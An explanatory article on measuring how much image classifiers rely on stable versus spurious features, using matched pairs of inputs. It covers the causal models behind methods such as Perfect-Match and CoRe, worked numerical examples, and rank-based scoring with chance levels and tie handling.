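# Measuring reliance on stable features with matched pairs of inputs

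## Why feature reliance is hard to measure

An image classifier is a program that learns from examples labelled by people to sort images into classes, such as the ten digits. In training it picks up features, which are properties of the input that help predict the label. Several features may predict the label at once. The classifier's reliance on a feature is how much its predictions change when that feature changes. Some features still predict the label when the data come from a new hospital or a new camera, and others don't, so anyone deploying a classifier wants to know which features it relies on. Accuracy, the obvious thing to measure, often doesn't show this.

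Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem with a small task in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9) in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. Then they coloured every image red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training batch and 90% in another. A network trained in the ordinary way on both batches was right 87.4% of the time on them, but only 17.1% of the time on a third batch, where the colour agreed with the label in 10% of the images. A network trained the same way on grey copies of the digits was right 73.5% of the time on the training batches and 73.0% on the third.

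Anyone choosing between these two networks by their accuracy on familiar data would take the first, which scores 14 points higher. Someone who knows how Arjovsky and colleagues made the batches can tell from its 87.4% that it uses more than shape, since shape alone cannot get past 75%. But that limit comes from the flipped labels, and nobody knows the corresponding limit for chest X-rays. Testing on new data reveals reliance on colour only if the new data happen to break the link between colour and label. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, compared training methods whose models scored within two points of each other on digits at unseen rotation angles but differed widely in how much they used colour.

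### Objects, domains and kinds of feature

An input, written x, is one image or other record as the model receives it. An object is the thing the input depicts, such as one patient or a particular handwritten 4. A class contains many objects, and two people's 4s can look different. A domain is a condition under which people collect or produce data, such as a rotation angle, a hospital or a scanner. Each of the three coloured batches is a domain, and one object can appear in several domains. The model converts each input into successive lists of numbers, layer by layer. The list at a chosen layer is the representation, Φ(x), and the remaining layers compute the prediction from it.

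A stable feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with two numerical features, X₁, which is a cause of the target Y, and X₂, which is an effect of it. X₁ has variance σ², which differs between domains. Y equals X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in every domain, so X₁ is stable. X₂ is not, because its best coefficient when used alone is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.98 when σ² is 20. Given both features, least-squares regression puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, or 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10. X₂ tracks Y more closely than X₁ does at that variance, so a method that minimises error relies mostly on X₂, which works only as long as nothing else changes X₂ in a new domain.

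Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, use a causal model in which the object fixes certain features, the causal features, and these determine the label. Causal features are stable in that model, but a stable feature need not be causal. If every scanner stamped the same mark on the image of every sick patient, the mark would be stable but would not be part of the illness. Shape is not always stable either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a reversed version of the coloured digits, in which colour keeps its relation to the label while the digit's relation to the label varies.

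A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data through a relation that can change or vanish elsewhere. This definition is deliberately loose because, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes, the literature has not agreed on a stricter one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that, during training, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks and, during deployment, carries none. Colour in the task of Arjovsky and colleagues is the field's stock example of a spurious feature, but it fails this definition because it still carries plenty of information about the label in their third batch, where the correlation is reversed.

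### Encoded, invariant, relied on

People who ask whether a model "uses colour" may mean one of three things. They may be asking whether the representation contains information about colour (encoding), whether the representation stays the same when only the image's colour changes (invariance), or whether the prediction depends on colour (reliance).

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define encoding as a property of a representation and use as a property of a classifier. A representation encodes a quantity M if the mutual information between them is above zero, meaning that knowing one tells you something about the other. A classifier f uses M if P(f(x) | do(M = m₁)) differs from P(f(x) | do(M = m₂)) for some values m₁ and m₂, where "do" means setting M from outside rather than just observing it. They also define decodability as whether a chosen type of probe, usually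 a simple linear model, can recover M from the representation.

Su and Zhang prove that a feature can be perfectly decodable from a representation and play no part in the prediction. Their representation consists of two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and their classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe recovers M exactly, but changing M never changes the output. Suppose M is the colour of a digit and Z is its shape. Repainting the digit then changes the representation but not the prediction. A score based on distances between representations would penalize this model for a feature it ignores.

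The reverse inference is safer. If repainting leaves Φ(x) unchanged and the later layers receive only Φ(x), the prediction cannot change. This holds only if Φ(x) is exactly unchanged, because later layers can amplify a small change into a different answer.

A probe can predict colour even from a representation that is invariant to it. Suppose a network receives only grey versions of the digits in the two training batches, and its representation holds only their shape. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, and the label matches the colour 85% of the time if the batches are equal in size. A probe on that representation can therefore guess the colour of the original image correctly 67.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15).

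Trained networks can also encode a feature without using it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) examines networks that predict the next state of a physical system. A linear probe recovered the system's energy almost perfectly, but overwriting the energy direction in the representation with other realistic values changed the prediction no more than overwriting a random direction did. Changing only the training objective made the prediction depend on the energy direction.

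*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) gives some idea of how often a model encodes a feature without relying on it, at least for models of electrical recordings from the scalp. It covers 63 signal features in each of 15 combinations of dataset and model, for 945 cases in total. The feature was encoded and erasing it made a measurable difference in 68.6% of cases. In 21.1% it was encoded but erasing it made no measurable difference, and in 10.4% it was not encoded. In nearly a quarter of the cases where a probe found the feature, it would have been wrong to conclude that the model used it.

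A weak probe result can also mislead. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count objects. They then copied internal activations from the run on one image into the run on another. In the last layers, a probe predicted the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet replacing the activations flipped the answer. The study tested one model on synthetic squares and rectangles, so it shows that this mismatch can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

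*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar mismatches in language models and recommends removing or changing the information, then checking whether the output changes as expected. The choice of layer is another difficulty. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data. It finds that shallow layers mostly pick up the spurious feature, while deep layers mostly lose the useful one. This pattern varies a lot between datasets and architectures, so a score computed at one layer may not carry over to another.

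### Why nobody can simply list the features and test them

If changing a feature is the proper test of reliance, then testing every feature requires first naming them all and then altering each one without damaging the rest of the image. The second step is hard even for features as familiar as shape and texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one kind of information at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy networks kept. A standard convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but 28% when they cut the image into a fine grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues had suggested that they rely on texture, but it used hybrid images that combined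 the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Tests on these images show which cue a model follows when the two conflict, but not how much it needs each cue when they agree.

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) objected that one operation may damage the image more than another. They estimated how much each operation blurs the differences between categories and compared operations at equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested then lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed. This does not quite refute the earlier result, because they also replaced the shuffling with a smooth distortion, and their estimate of damage relies on hand-designed image features, which are only one of many ways to measure it.

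In most tasks, even specifying the stable features is difficult. The stable features of an image are typically high-level properties such as the shape of a 4, which no single pixel contains. Mahajan and colleagues point out in their privacy paper that such properties must themselves be learned from data. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly place causes among the real-world concepts that the camera captures, not among the pixels. Checking directly whether a classifier uses shape would call for a shape detector, but for natural images that detector would be another trained model, which might not use shape either. More data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because in the causal model of Mahajan and colleagues, different choices of causal features fit the observed data equally well.

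Listing the spurious features instead does not look easier. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that the patient groups on which a medical model fails may not be fully known until after deployment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the clinically important groups changed with new variants, vaccination and treatment practice, so a list made in spring 2020 would have been out of date within about a year.

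### Matched pairs and the training methods

Matched pairs let us measure reliance on stable features without having to list those features. For example, we can rotate one handwritten 4 by 15 degrees and by 60 degrees. Both images contain whatever makes the original a 4, and they differ only in rotation. If a model's representation depends mainly on what the object fixes, it should place these two images closer to each other than to other people's 4s. We can score this across many pairs, for instance by ranking all candidate partners by distance and noting where the true one falls. The comparison with other candidates is necessary because a useless representation that maps every input to the same point also keeps all pairs together. Pairs are easy to make by rotating images, but they may not exist at all for patients at different hospitals.

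Most experiments with these scores compare models trained in different ways. The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the data from all domains and picks the model h with the lowest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ). Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. Common-specific low-rank decomposition (CSD) splits the final layer's weights into a shared part and domain-specific parts, and predicts with only the shared part.

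The three matching methods add a penalty to the ordinary loss, proportional to the distance between the representations of paired inputs from different domains. They differ in where the pairs come from:

- Random-Match pairs inputs of the same class at random, so it may pull together two 4s of quite different shape.
- MatchDG learns its pairs, by repeatedly matching each input with its nearest same-class neighbour from another domain while it trains the representation.
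- Perfect-Match uses the true matched pairs and therefore has to know them.

For real images without known partners, a variant called Hybrid combines MatchDG's learned pairs with pairs made by altering an image, for example by flipping it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a good matched-pair score means low reliance on spurious features. A causal argument gives a reason to expect that it does, and anyone can calculate the score by hand for small constructed representations. Researchers have trained models on rotated digits and clothing images, where they know the true match for every image, and have scrambled a known spurious feature to see whether the predictions change. Other tests need no pairs, including accuracy in unseen domains and membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour which examples were in its training data. Outside constructed datasets, the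 closest thing to a matched pair is a repeated measurement of the same patient or specimen.

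## What theory says two inputs from one object can reveal

The case for matched pairs rests on a model of how an image and its label come about. Mahajan and colleagues write it as a structural causal model, a list of equations that each compute one variable from its causes and some random noise. For a chest X-ray the steps are:

1. A patient's true condition, together with chance, produces the object, which here is the patient: o = g_o(y_true, ε_o, ε_od). The noise ε_od can be correlated with the domain, so two hospitals may see different kinds of patient even among people with the same disease.
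2. The object alone fixes the causal features: x_c = g_xc(o). This step has no noise, so all images of one patient share the same x_c.
3. The object and the domain d together produce other high-level features, such as the patient's position in the frame: x_a = g_xa(d, o, ε_xa).
4. Both sets of features, with more noise, produce the image: x = g_x(x_c, x_a, ε_x).
5. Someone assigns the label on the strength of the causal features: y = h(x_c, ε_y).

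The model contains both a true class and an assigned label because researchers disagree about whether the class causes the input or the input causes the class. A disease causes what appears on an X-ray, for example, while the shape of a written digit causes an annotator to label it "4". The independence results below hold whether we treat the true class or the assigned label as the class.

Moving to another domain changes x_a but not the object, so x_c stays the same. Once we know x_c, the domain adds no information about the label, so the best prediction from x_c is the same in every domain, including new ones. Because x_c is not observed, Mahajan and colleagues look for conditions that it satisfies and that a training method could impose on the representation Φ(x). They derive two: x_c does not change with the domain for a given object, and it carries information about the object. The second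 condition is needed because a constant Φ would satisfy the first.

Neither condition involves the label, so the shape of a patient's ribs satisfies both even if it has nothing to do with pneumonia. Matching can remove features that the domain changes, but selecting among the features that the object fixes depends on the classification loss.

### Why matching whole classes fails

Several earlier methods worked with classes instead of objects. They required Φ(x) to have the same distribution in every domain among inputs of one class. Mahajan and colleagues show with two variables how this can go wrong. The model sees x₁ = x_c + α and x₂ = α, where α is a number that depends on the domain. The label is 1 when x_c is at least 0. Within each class x_c is uniform over a range, and the ranges differ between domains:

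| Domain | α | x_c, class 1 | x_c, class 0 | x₁, class 1 | x₁, class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, x₁ has exactly the same distribution in both training domains, so it passes the class-matching test. A threshold of 1.5 on x₁ also separates the training classes perfectly. In the test domain, however, x₁ equals x_c, and only a quarter of class 1 lies above 1.5. All of class 0 lies below it, so with classes of equal size the accuracy is (25% + 100%)/2 = 62.5%. Any threshold between 1 and 2 fits the training data perfectly, but test accuracy falls from 75% to 50% as the threshold rises over that range.

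The difference x₁ − x₂ equals x_c and has 100% accuracy in all three domains. Yet it fails the class-matching test, because x_c for class 1 ranges from 1 to 3 in one training domain and from 0 to 2 in the other. A method that enforces class matching would therefore choose the wrong feature over this one.

One matched pair is enough to distinguish the two. For an object with x_c = 1.5, x₁ is 2.5 in the first training domain and 3.5 in the second, while x₁ − x₂ is 1.5 in both.

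The problem arises because the domains contain different objects. If x_c had the same distribution within each class in every domain, class matching would in principle lead to a representation that depends on the domain only through x_c, though in practice it can fail even then, as the same group shows with a synthetic task. When the objects differ, the causal features themselves violate both the class-matching condition and the simpler condition that Φ(x) have the same distribution in every domain regardless of class. More data would not help a method that enforces either condition.

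### Why the causal features remain ambiguous

Knowing which object each input came from is not enough to fully determine x_c. Mahajan and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that different choices of x_c can produce exactly the same data on inputs, labels, domains and objects, even if someone can change the domain at will.

In their example, y = o and x = o + o·d. One explanation is that x_c = o, the label equals x_c, and the image equals x_c plus o·d. Another is that x_c = o³, and both the label and the image use its cube root. Both explanations give the same labels and images in every domain, so no experiment on those variables can distinguish them. x_c could equally be any other invertible function of o.

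This ambiguity does not harm prediction, because all these candidates hold the same information and the later layers can undo the cube, but it matters more for a score that ranks candidates by distance. Take an object at o = 1 and two others at −0.2 and 2.1. The object at 2.1 is nearer in o (1.1 against 1.2), but the object at −0.2 is nearer in o³ (about 1.0 against 8.3). The choice of scale makes no difference if a representation places true partners at exactly the same point. If it places them only roughly together, a partner's rank depends partly on a scale that the data do not determine.

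### The Perfect-Match objective and its guarantee

Since they cannot identify x_c, Mahajan and colleagues settle for representations that do not vary with the domain for a given object. Perfect-Match minimises the classification loss over the training domains, subject to

Σ dist(Φ(x_j), Φ(x_k)) = 0,

where the sum runs over all matched pairs x_j and x_k from different domains. In practice the constraint becomes a penalty, and training minimises

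Σ_d L_d(h(Φ(x)), y) + λ Σ dist(Φ(x_j), Φ(x_k)).

Here L_d is the loss in domain d, h is the part of the network after the representation, and λ sets the weight given to the pairs.

Their Theorem 1 makes two claims about this objective. The first is that the representations with zero distance on all matched pairs include x_c itself. This follows almost at once from the model, because every image of an object has the same x_c. The second is that, for some value of λ, the classifier that minimises the penalised loss is the best possible one, which predicts the expected label given x_c. The second claim needs these assumptions:

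- The number of examples in each training domain goes to infinity, and we know the true pairs.
- The loss is one that the conditional expectation minimises, such as squared error or cross-entropy.
- The domain affects features with some randomness. Formally, P(X_a | O, D) < 1 for every high-level feature X_a that the domain directly causes, so the object and the domain do not together fix its exact value.

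The proof of the second claim is by contradiction. Suppose Φ has zero distance on all pairs but depends on some feature X_a that the domain affects. Because that effect is partly random, two images of one object will sometimes differ in X_a, and then their representations will differ too. So Φ can depend only on x_c. A constant Φ would also have zero distance, but the classification loss excludes it by favouring whichever function of x_c predicts best. That function is the same in every training domain, since the domain does not affect x_c.

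The theorem concerns the classifier and leaves a lot of freedom in the representation. A network that maps every handwritten 4 to one point and every 7 to another can satisfy it, even though the true partner of a 4 is then no closer to it than any other 4. The proof also compares inputs from the training domains, so it constrains Φ only on inputs that those domains can produce. If training covers angles up to 60 degrees, the matching condition does not determine what Φ does at 90 degrees, which must depend on something else, such as the network's architecture.

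### The memorised rotation

Mahajan and colleagues point out an exception to the second claim. In the rotated-digit benchmark, all digits in a domain are rotated by the same angle. The object and the domain therefore determine the rotated image, so P(X_a | O, D) = 1 and the theorem does not apply.

With two training domains, one upright and one at some angle α, a network can memorise how to turn the α images back. The distance between its representations of matched images is then zero for every pair, but the correction is wrong at any other angle. This is awkward because the same paper compares learned matches with true ones on two benchmarks, rotated digits and rotated clothing images, both at fixed angles from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of 15.

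The two-variable example has the same gap, since α takes one fixed value per domain. Consider

Φ = x₁ − x₂ − (x₂ − 1)(x₂ − 2).

The product is zero when x₂ is 1 or 2, so Φ equals x_c in both training domains. It classifies every training input correctly and keeps all matched pairs together. In the test domain x₂ is 0, so the product is 2 and Φ becomes x_c − 2. Because that is never above zero, the model puts nearly every input in class 0 and is right 50% of the time. This is lower than the accuracy with x₁, and the failure can't be detected from the training pairs.

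Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that limits on model size make training less likely to reach such solutions. They argue that as the number of domains grows, one transformation that ignores the angle may be simpler to learn than a separate correction for each angle. The formula above fits this reasoning because it needs a quadratic term, which a linear model could not express. But large networks can express far more complex functions, so the conjecture may not hold for them.

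A more direct remedy is to turn each digit by a random amount around the nominal angle. This would satisfy the assumption, though it would still not determine what happens far outside the training range. Someone who only wants to measure a model can also compute the score on pairs that include an angle absent from its training data. In the two-variable example, Φ is x_c for one input in such a pair and x_c − 2 for the other, which shows that Φ depends on more than x_c.

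### An earlier version: penalising variance within an object

The causal model extends one that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) present in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*. They divide the features behind an image into core features, which the class and the object's identity determine, and style features, which outside interventions can shift. They need an identifier, such as a person's name, for at least some of the images, but not a record of the domain.

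Their method, CoRe, groups the training images by class and identifier and penalises the variance of the predictions within each group:

(1/m) Σ_j (1/|S_j|) Σ_{i in S_j} (f(x_i) − μ_j)².

Here S_j is the j-th of m groups, f is the prediction and μ_j is the group's average prediction. For a group of two images with predictions a and b, the variance is (a − b)²/4, so the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the two predictions. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen apply it to the logits, the network's raw class scores. Mahajan and colleagues use the last layer of the network as Φ in their experiments, so the two methods penalise nearly the same quantity.

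CoRe can work with few groups. In one constructed example with 20,000 points, 500 of them grouped, a style feature separated the classes well in training but shifted for class 1 in the test data. Ordinary training misclassified all of class 1 and had an error rate of about 51%. Points in the same group differed only along the style direction. With a penalty weight of 1, the decision boundary lined up with that direction and the error fell to almost zero.

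Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove two results about robustness. The first covers arbitrarily large shifts in style, but only for two-class logistic regression in which the style features enter the image linearly. It also assumes that style can vary in every direction within each group, that the style dimensions have separate effects on the image, and that there are at least as many grouped examples as style dimensions. With an infinitely strong penalty, the worst-case loss of CoRe then approaches the lowest achievable value as the sample grows, while that of ordinary training is infinite.

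Linearity allows such a strong guarantee. If a small change in some direction doesn't affect a linear predictor's output, a large change in that direction doesn't either, so a correction that works at one angle cannot fail at the next.

The second result drops the linearity but covers only small shifts. Let ξ be the size of the shift, measured against how much style already varies within an object, and let ζ be an upper bound on that existing variance. Then

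worst-case loss = training-distribution loss + √ξ · C + an error of order max(ξ, ζ),

where C is the average standard deviation of the loss within a group. So the variation among images of one object tells us, to a first approximation, how much a shift in style could hurt. The formula also gives the right penalty weight, √ξ. If we expect ξ to be four times as large, we should double the weight. But the result needs a smooth loss, and it describes the whole population, not a finite sample. Under larger shifts the terms it leaves out can dominate.

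### What pairs reveal without labels

Perfect-Match and CoRe both use class labels. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) study what pairs can reveal without labels. They split the hidden variables behind an image into content, which is identical in both images of a pair, and style, which may change. Content may influence style. They want a representation that contains all the information about content and nothing else, which makes it an invertible function of the content. They call this block-identifiability.

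This result is compatible with Proposition 2 because the two use different standards. Mahajan and colleagues count x_c = o and x_c = o³ as different answers and conclude that the data cannot determine which is correct. Von Kügelgen and colleagues count them as the same answer because an invertible function links them. Their result still leaves the distances between objects undetermined.

They assume the following:

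- A smooth, smoothly invertible process turns the hidden variables into the image.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and almost every combination of them has positive density.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing between the two images, possibly together with others, and when it changes it can take any value in some neighbourhood of the old one.
- We know how many content variables there are.

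Under these assumptions, an encoder provably recovers the content if it is invertible and minimises the average squared distance between the content parts of paired representations. Practical networks are rarely invertible, so another version of the proof has training also maximise the entropy of the representation, a measure of how spread out it is. This prevents collapse more thoroughly than a classification loss does. A classification loss only requires the encoder to keep what predicts the label, whereas maximising entropy rewards it for keeping all the content, including the differences between one 4 and another.

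Both versions concern the exact optimum with unlimited data. They also assume that the style variable can change to any value near its old one. A fixed rotation always changes it by the same amount, so the rotated digits violate an assumption of these later theorems as well as one of Theorem 1.

In simulations that met the assumptions, a regression from the encoder's representation explained 98% to 100% of the variance in content. It also explained 80% of the variance in style when style depended on content, compared with 7% in the simplest setting. When content influences style, a representation of content alone helps to predict style, just as a probe can guess the colour of a digit from its shape. The 80% therefore need not mean that the representation encoded style separately.

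Von Kügelgen and colleagues had more trouble with images. They trained an encoder on pictures of three-dimensional objects, pairing each picture with a copy turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a linear classifier could then predict the object's class from the representation with a score of only 0.33, while the score for background hue was 0.99. When they instead changed the rotation variables inside the scene and rendered it again, the score for class was 1.00. Turning a finished picture moves the object as well as rotating it, so several style variables change together, which may violate the assumption about style. Turning the picture also leaves the background hue unchanged, so the encoder could use hue to align the pairs.

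This training used no labels, so the result does not carry over directly to Perfect-Match, whose classification loss would have penalized an encoder that lost the class. The result does show what the pairs contribute by themselves. Content is whatever the pairs share, and the choice of transformation determines what that is. If we rotate red and green digits, the colour stays the same within each pair, so the matching penalty gives a model no reason to drop it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in choosing transformations for medical imaging.

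Later work extends the idea to views that each record only part of the scene. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove that training can recover the information shared by any subset of views, up to a smooth invertible function. They use one encoder per view and contrastive learning, which makes the representations of matched inputs more similar and those of other inputs less similar. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the method can learn an indicator function that selects which dimensions to align for each pair of views. With two scanners, a sign of disease that only one of them detects would be left out of the shared information, even if it is useful for diagnosis.

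*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) describes a test of this method on a physical apparatus whose true factors the experimenters knew. The method consistently recovered the shared factors. However, the experimenters specified which factors each group of views shared, as Yao and colleagues had done in their own experiments, so the test does not show that the method can work without that information.

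Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, go further and recover each hidden variable separately instead of in a block. They do not assume a particular family of distributions for the hidden variables, and they add a component that identifies which variables the kinds of data share.

### What other methods assume in place of pairs

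Matched pairs are hard to obtain, and working without them requires assumptions. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls a predictor invariant if its prediction for each example stays the same when only the spurious attribute changes. It describes how to train such a predictor on data from one domain, with a guarantee for other domains that have a compatible causal structure. But the analyst has to know whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. The matching condition of Mahajan and colleagues is the same in either case.

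Other results rely on comparing whole distributions instead of pairs of inputs. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) covers two such results. Timilsina and colleagues recover shared components from unpaired data if the hidden variables mix linearly. Shrestha and Fu separate content from style without knowing how many variables each has, provided the representation is sparse. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) drops the usual requirement that the hidden variables be statistically independent, but the styles must still differ enough between domains. Aligning distributions makes sense only if content has the same distribution in every domain. The two-variable example violates this condition, so matched pairs remain more informative when hospitals see different patients.

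Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, match on the spurious feature instead of the object. They train an ordinary classifier in a single domain and assume that it has learned the spurious feature. Then they draw a subsample in which its predictions carry no information about the label and train a second classifier on that. For example, if most 0s are red and most 1s are green, the subsample balances the colours within each digit. But if the first classifier learned shape instead, the same procedure would remove the link between shape and the label. Li and Xie propose a way to test their assumption, but it needs some extra information about the domain.

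Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study models that score a language model's answers as people would. These models may, for example, favour long answers. If a variable such as length can stand in for the spurious features and visibly shifts their distribution, Ng and colleagues can recover, up to an invertible function, the hidden variables that are independent of it.

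Without a stand-in, the method uses scores from several human labellers. If each labeller's score is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, the method can recover the variables that all the labellers use. For these to be the right ones, every labeller must rely on all the non-spurious variables, and no spurious variable may influence every labeller. If all the labellers prefer long answers, the method cannot distinguish length from quality, just as matching cannot remove a colour that both images of every pair share.

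## How matched pairs are scored

Mahajan and colleagues used rank-based scores in their matching paper to test whether MatchDG had learned the right pairs. They knew the true partner of every rotated digit, so they could count how often MatchDG found it and measure how close it came when it didn't. In their privacy paper, they calculated one of these scores, the mean rank, in the same way to compare the extent to which different models had learned stable features.

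### Ranking the true partner

1. Choose a layer, whose output is Φ(x), and a distance between representations, such as the ordinary Euclidean distance.
2. Take an input from one domain, such as an upright 4.
3. Sort a pool of candidates from another domain by their distance from that input.
4. Note the position r of the true partner, where 1 means nearest.
5. Repeat this for all m matched pairs and average.

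The scores differ only in what they average:

overlap = (1/m) Σ 1[r = 1]

top-k overlap = (1/m) Σ 1[r ≤ k]

mean rank = (1/m) Σ r

mean reciprocal rank = (1/m) Σ 1/r

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Mahajan and colleagues report the first three, with k = 10. They define overlap as the share of true pairs that the learned matching also contains. Since MatchDG matches nearest neighbours, this amounts to counting how often the true partner ranks first. Mean reciprocal rank is commonly used to evaluate search engines, where the correct search result corresponds to the partner.

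Suppose three handwritten 4s, called A, B and C, have one-dimensional representations 0, 5 and 9 in domain 1, and 1, 8 and 7 in domain 2. The distances are:

| Input in domain 1 | to A (at 1) | to B (at 8) | to C (at 7) | Partner's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (at 0) | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| B (at 5) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C (at 9) | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The mean rank is (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.67. The overlap is one third, the top-2 overlap is 100%, and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 0.67.

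Mean rank and mean reciprocal rank can lead to very different judgments of the same model. If a model ranks the partner first in 99 of 100 pairs and 1,000th in the other, its mean rank is about 11, because the one distant partner contributes most of the sum. A model that ranks every partner 11th has the same mean rank, but its mean reciprocal rank is 0.09, compared with 0.99 for the first model. A few distant partners can greatly increase the mean rank, whereas mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on how many partners come first or nearly first. It therefore makes sense to report both, or to show the whole distribution of ranks.

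### Chance level and pool size

If a representation holds no information about which candidate is the partner, the partner is equally likely to land in any of the n places. Its expected rank is then

(1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2.

The expected overlap is 1/n and the expected top-k overlap is k/n. For the mean reciprocal rank, the chance level is (1 + ½ + … + 1/n)/n. With three candidates, these levels are 2 for the mean rank, 33% for the overlap, 67% for the top-2 overlap and 0.61 for the mean reciprocal rank. So the overlap in the example is exactly what guessing would give, although the mean rank is a little better than chance. (With only three pairs, neither figure would mean much.)

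Since the chance level depends on n, mean ranks from pools of different sizes are hard to compare. A normalised rank removes most of the difficulty:

normalised rank = (mean rank − 1)/(n − 1).

The score is 0 if every partner comes first, 0.5 at chance and 1 if every partner comes last. In the example, it is 0.67/2 = 0.33. When classes differ in size, so do the pools, and each rank should be normalised using its own pool before averaging. Tenth place is near chance among 20 candidates but very good among 1,000.

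Dividing the rank by the number of candidates can make a large difference. On rotated clothing images, Mahajan and colleagues found a mean rank of 36.1 for ERM with 2,000 training images per domain and 224.3 with 10,000. They suggest that the rank is lower with the smaller dataset because it offers fewer alternatives to the true partner. If the ten classes are equally common and the candidates share the input's class, the pools hold 200 and 1,000 images. The normalised ranks are then 0.18 and 0.22, so most of the sixfold difference disappears. The remaining difference may reflect a real difference between the models, since one trained on five times as much data.

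### Choices that affect the rank

The candidate pool can contain only inputs of the same class or inputs of every class. Adding candidates can never improve a partner's rank, but it can greatly improve the normalised rank. For example, a network might separate ten digit classes perfectly but be unable to tell one 4 from another. With 200 candidates per class, the partner's expected rank is 100.5 in either pool. The normalised rank is 0.5 in the same-class pool, which is chance, but (100.5 − 1)/1,999 = 0.05 in the pool of 2,000, which looks excellent. The same-class pool is therefore the better choice for testing whether a model can distinguish objects of the same class.

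Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, showed a network a target object and a pool of only five candidates, one of which was the same object under another random transformation. They counted how often the candidate with the most similar representation was the right one. Guessing gives 20%. Networks trained on the transformation in question scored about 90% on objects from unseen classes, and about 70% when the transformation was a change of viewpoint. The candidates came at random from ten classes. If every class was equally likely, none of the four wrong candidates shared the target's class in about two thirds of the trials (0.9⁴ = 0.66). In those trials, a network could succeed by recognising the kind of object. A 90% score on this test is therefore a much weaker result than a 90% overlap among 200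 images of the same digit.

**Ties.** Suppose the calculation starts from domain 2 instead. C, at 7, now lies at distance 2 from both its partner at 9 and B at 5. Its rank is 1 if we resolve the tie in its favour and 2 if we don't. A fair rule is to average over the tied places:

r = (number of strictly nearer candidates) + (t + 1)/2,

where t is the number of tied candidates, including the partner. Here that gives 1.5. The rule matters most for a constant representation, in which all candidates tie. Counting only strictly nearer candidates would give every partner rank 1 and award a perfect score to a useless network. Averaging gives the chance level, (n + 1)/2.

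The mean rank depends on which domain the search starts from. Starting from domain 2, the partners of A, B and C rank 1, 2 and 1.5, so the mean rank is 1.5 instead of 1.67. The distance between two partners is the same in both directions, but their ranks can differ because each is compared with a different set of candidates. One can calculate the mean rank in both directions and average the two. For each class, MatchDG starts from a base domain, the one with the most examples of that class, and searches the other domains for matches.

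Ranks can start at 0 or 1, and many programming languages number the first item in a list 0. Starting at 0 lowers the mean rank by exactly one, which hardly matters when the mean is 224 but matters a great deal when it is near 1. The chance level becomes (n − 1)/2, and 1 must be added back to each rank before taking its reciprocal to avoid dividing by zero.

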